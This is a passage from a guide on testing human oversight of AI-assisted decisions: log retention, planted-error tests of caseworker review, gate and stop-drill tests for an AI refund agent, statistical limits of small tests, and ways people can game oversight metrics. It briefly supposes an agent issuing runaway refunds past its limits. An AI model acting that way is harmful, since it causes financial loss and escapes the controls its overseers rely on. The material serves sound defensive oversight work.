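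An organisation can keep sensitive data in a separate store and put only a reference to it in the log. It can then delete the data without breaking the chain of records. After the deletion, the log is still evidence that a decision took place, but it no longer helps anyone understand that decision.

The AI Act requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. But the GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. If the office deletes each record after six months and discovers the bonus fault after 18 months, the software will have wrongly refused 1,080 people (60 a month), and the office will be able to identify only the most recent 360.

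The office can base its retention period on two legitimate purposes, helping people contest decisions and correcting faults. It could keep the full record until the time for appeals and legal claims has passed, and longer if a case is open. After that, it could keep the software version, the reason and the result without anything that identifies the claimant. An investigator could then still count the people affected by an old fault, but the office could no longer identify them to pay them.

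Records of human steps also contain data about staff. A manager could use the time stamps to rank caseworkers by speed, which would discourage the careful review that the records are meant to show. The office should set written limits on that use.

### Testing each control

A complete record can show that a caseworker opened a file, but the office still needs to know whether caseworkers notice errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking oversight. With a checklist, an auditor asks, for example, whether overseers have been trained on the system's limits and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor a system for a set time, and researchers measure how many bad outputs the overseers detect and correctly override.

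Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can satisfy one without reducing any risk. Experiments measure whether the controls reduce risk, but they need specialist skills, and their results may not hold in other workplaces. Someone also has to decide whether to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist's results are unclear. Their position paper doesn't test either method.

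It makes more sense for the benefits office to measure detection first than to wait for an unclear checklist, because good and poor reviews can leave the same paperwork. If detection is low, the office can use the checklist to find out why. The test is also affordable if the office only wants to know its own detection rate. Reviewing 100 planted files takes 20 hours and costs $600, plus the time to prepare them.

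| Control | Test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Put files with known errors into the normal queue | Share of errors caught |
| Gate | Request actions that the rules prohibit | Whether each one is blocked, and by which rule |
| Appeals | Send complaints whose correct result is known | Whether the result, payment and corrected record follow, and when |
| Stop | Raise an alarm without warning and time the response | Time until the last action takes effect |

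Planted files should resemble real mistakes. The office could adapt old refusals that claimants overturned on appeal, changing the names and dates. It should also plant some correct refusals, to measure how often reviewers reverse them. No planted file should lead to a real notice, just as none of the dangerous commands ran in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

The choice of planted errors strongly affects the result. Suppose half of the real errors come from facts missing from the file, while every planted error is visible in the file. Caseworkers who catch 60% of the planted errors may then catch only 30% of the real ones. To test for missing facts, the office has to plant files that caseworkers can correct only by checking payroll records or calling a test claimant.

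Testers at the refund company could use test accounts so that no money leaves the company. They could ask for $400 back on a $40 order, send two $80 requests at the same moment, and try to reach the payment system without going through the gate. They should repeat some of these requests with the order database disconnected. They should also send ordinary refund requests, because a gate that blocks everything would pass all the other tests.

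Test complaints can expose failures that an office's own statistics don't show. The New York State Comptroller's test calls about New York City's hiring law did this. A benefits office could submit 20 appeals from test claimants, including some by post and some on grounds that the online form doesn't list. Senior managers should approve the exercise, and the staff who hear appeals should not know which cases are tests.

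A stop drill should sometimes happen at night or when the usual supervisor is away. The drill's timer should run until the payment system sends its last refund.

### How much a test result proves

If reviewers catch 15 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their detection rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23%. If there are 200 wrong refusals a month, reviewers probably catch between 19 and 47 of them. This range accounts only for chance, so it is likely to be too high if the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, and it is too narrow if one unusually careful caseworker handled most of the files.

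Small tests are poor at detecting improvement. If the office trains its caseworkers and they then catch 25 of another 100 planted errors, the catch rate is ten percentage points higher than in the first round. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of about 21, so the training may have had no effect. With 400 files in each round and the same catch rates, the interval would run from a rise of about 4 points to one of about 16, which is good evidence of a real gain.

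Even if a company runs 20 stop drills without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. At that rate, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the company would need about 300 successes in a row.

Nobody will halt a live refund service 300 times to test the stop, but the company could have software revoke a test agent's credentials every night and check that the payment system rejects the agent's next request. This would test one part of the stop 300 times in ten months. The full drills would still be needed, because the nightly test does not check whether a supervisor notices the alarm.

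Repeating the same test adds little when a gate uses an exact rule. If the gate blocks one $400 refund on a $40 order, it will almost certainly block the next 999 identical requests. Testers learn more by varying the amount, the timing and the route. A gate that uses an AI model can give different results for similar requests, so testing it requires a larger sample of realistic cases.

### Five measures and how they can mislead

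An organisation can track its controls with a few numbers, provided that the people who read them know their faults.

| Measure | How it can mislead | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted errors may be easier than real ones | Plant obvious errors or warn the reviewers |
| Override rate | It includes reversals of correct refusals, and it falls when the software improves | Set a quota, which reviewers meet by changing files at random |
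| Time to stop | A drill begins with an alarm, but a real fault may go unnoticed for an hour | Announce the drill, or stop the clock before queued payments have cleared |
| Share of decisions contested | A low share can mean good decisions or a hidden appeal form | Make appealing harder |
| Time to remedy | It covers only the people who won | Count to the appeal decision, not the payment |

Claimants contest only about 1% of the benefits office's refusals. If those who win receive their money within 30 days on average, both figures look reassuring but are misleading, because they leave out an estimated 156 people who were wrongly refused and never receive anything. The office should publish that estimate next to the time to remedy.

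Each measure needs a check that would expose the easiest way of gaming it. The office should report the detection rate together with the share of correct refusals that reviewers wrongly reverse. If fewer claimants contest decisions, the office should telephone a sample of those refused and ask whether they knew how to appeal. Someone outside the claims department, such as internal audit, should choose the planted files and the times of the drills.

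### Putting the results in the risk register

These results can replace the word "medium" in a risk register. To estimate what share of the software's refusals are wrong, the office could have independent caseworkers re-decide a random sample of 300, using payroll records as well as the files. At 15 minutes each, that takes 75 hours. If they find 30 wrong refusals, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%.

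| Risk | Measured frequency | Latest test of the control | Remaining risk | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | 10% of refusals (7% to 14%) | Reviewers caught 15 of 100 planted errors (9% to 23%); the target is 60 | About 170 people a month | Show payroll mismatches to reviewers, then test again |
| Runaway refunds | One fault in the past year | 20 of 20 stop drills worked; the slowest took seven minutes | About $2,800 after an alarm, more if the stop fails or the alarm is late | Repeat the drill after the next update |

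The figure of 170 combines two uncertain estimates, and its plausible range is roughly 120 to 240. It is still far more useful to the managers who have to accept the remaining risk, because they can no longer record "human review" as the treatment and assume it works.

The register also needs a date for each result, because an update or a change of staff can make the result obsolete. It also needs a threshold for action, set in advance. Suppose the office improves its review until it catches 60% of planted errors. If nothing has changed, reviewers in a later test of 100 files, each with one planted error, would catch 51 or fewer only about 4% of the time, so a result that low should start an investigation.

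If the office writes the 60% target into its treatment plan as a requirement, a detection rate of 15% is a nonconformity under ISO/IEC 42001. Clause 10.2 then obliges the office to deal with it, even if every caseworker opened every file.
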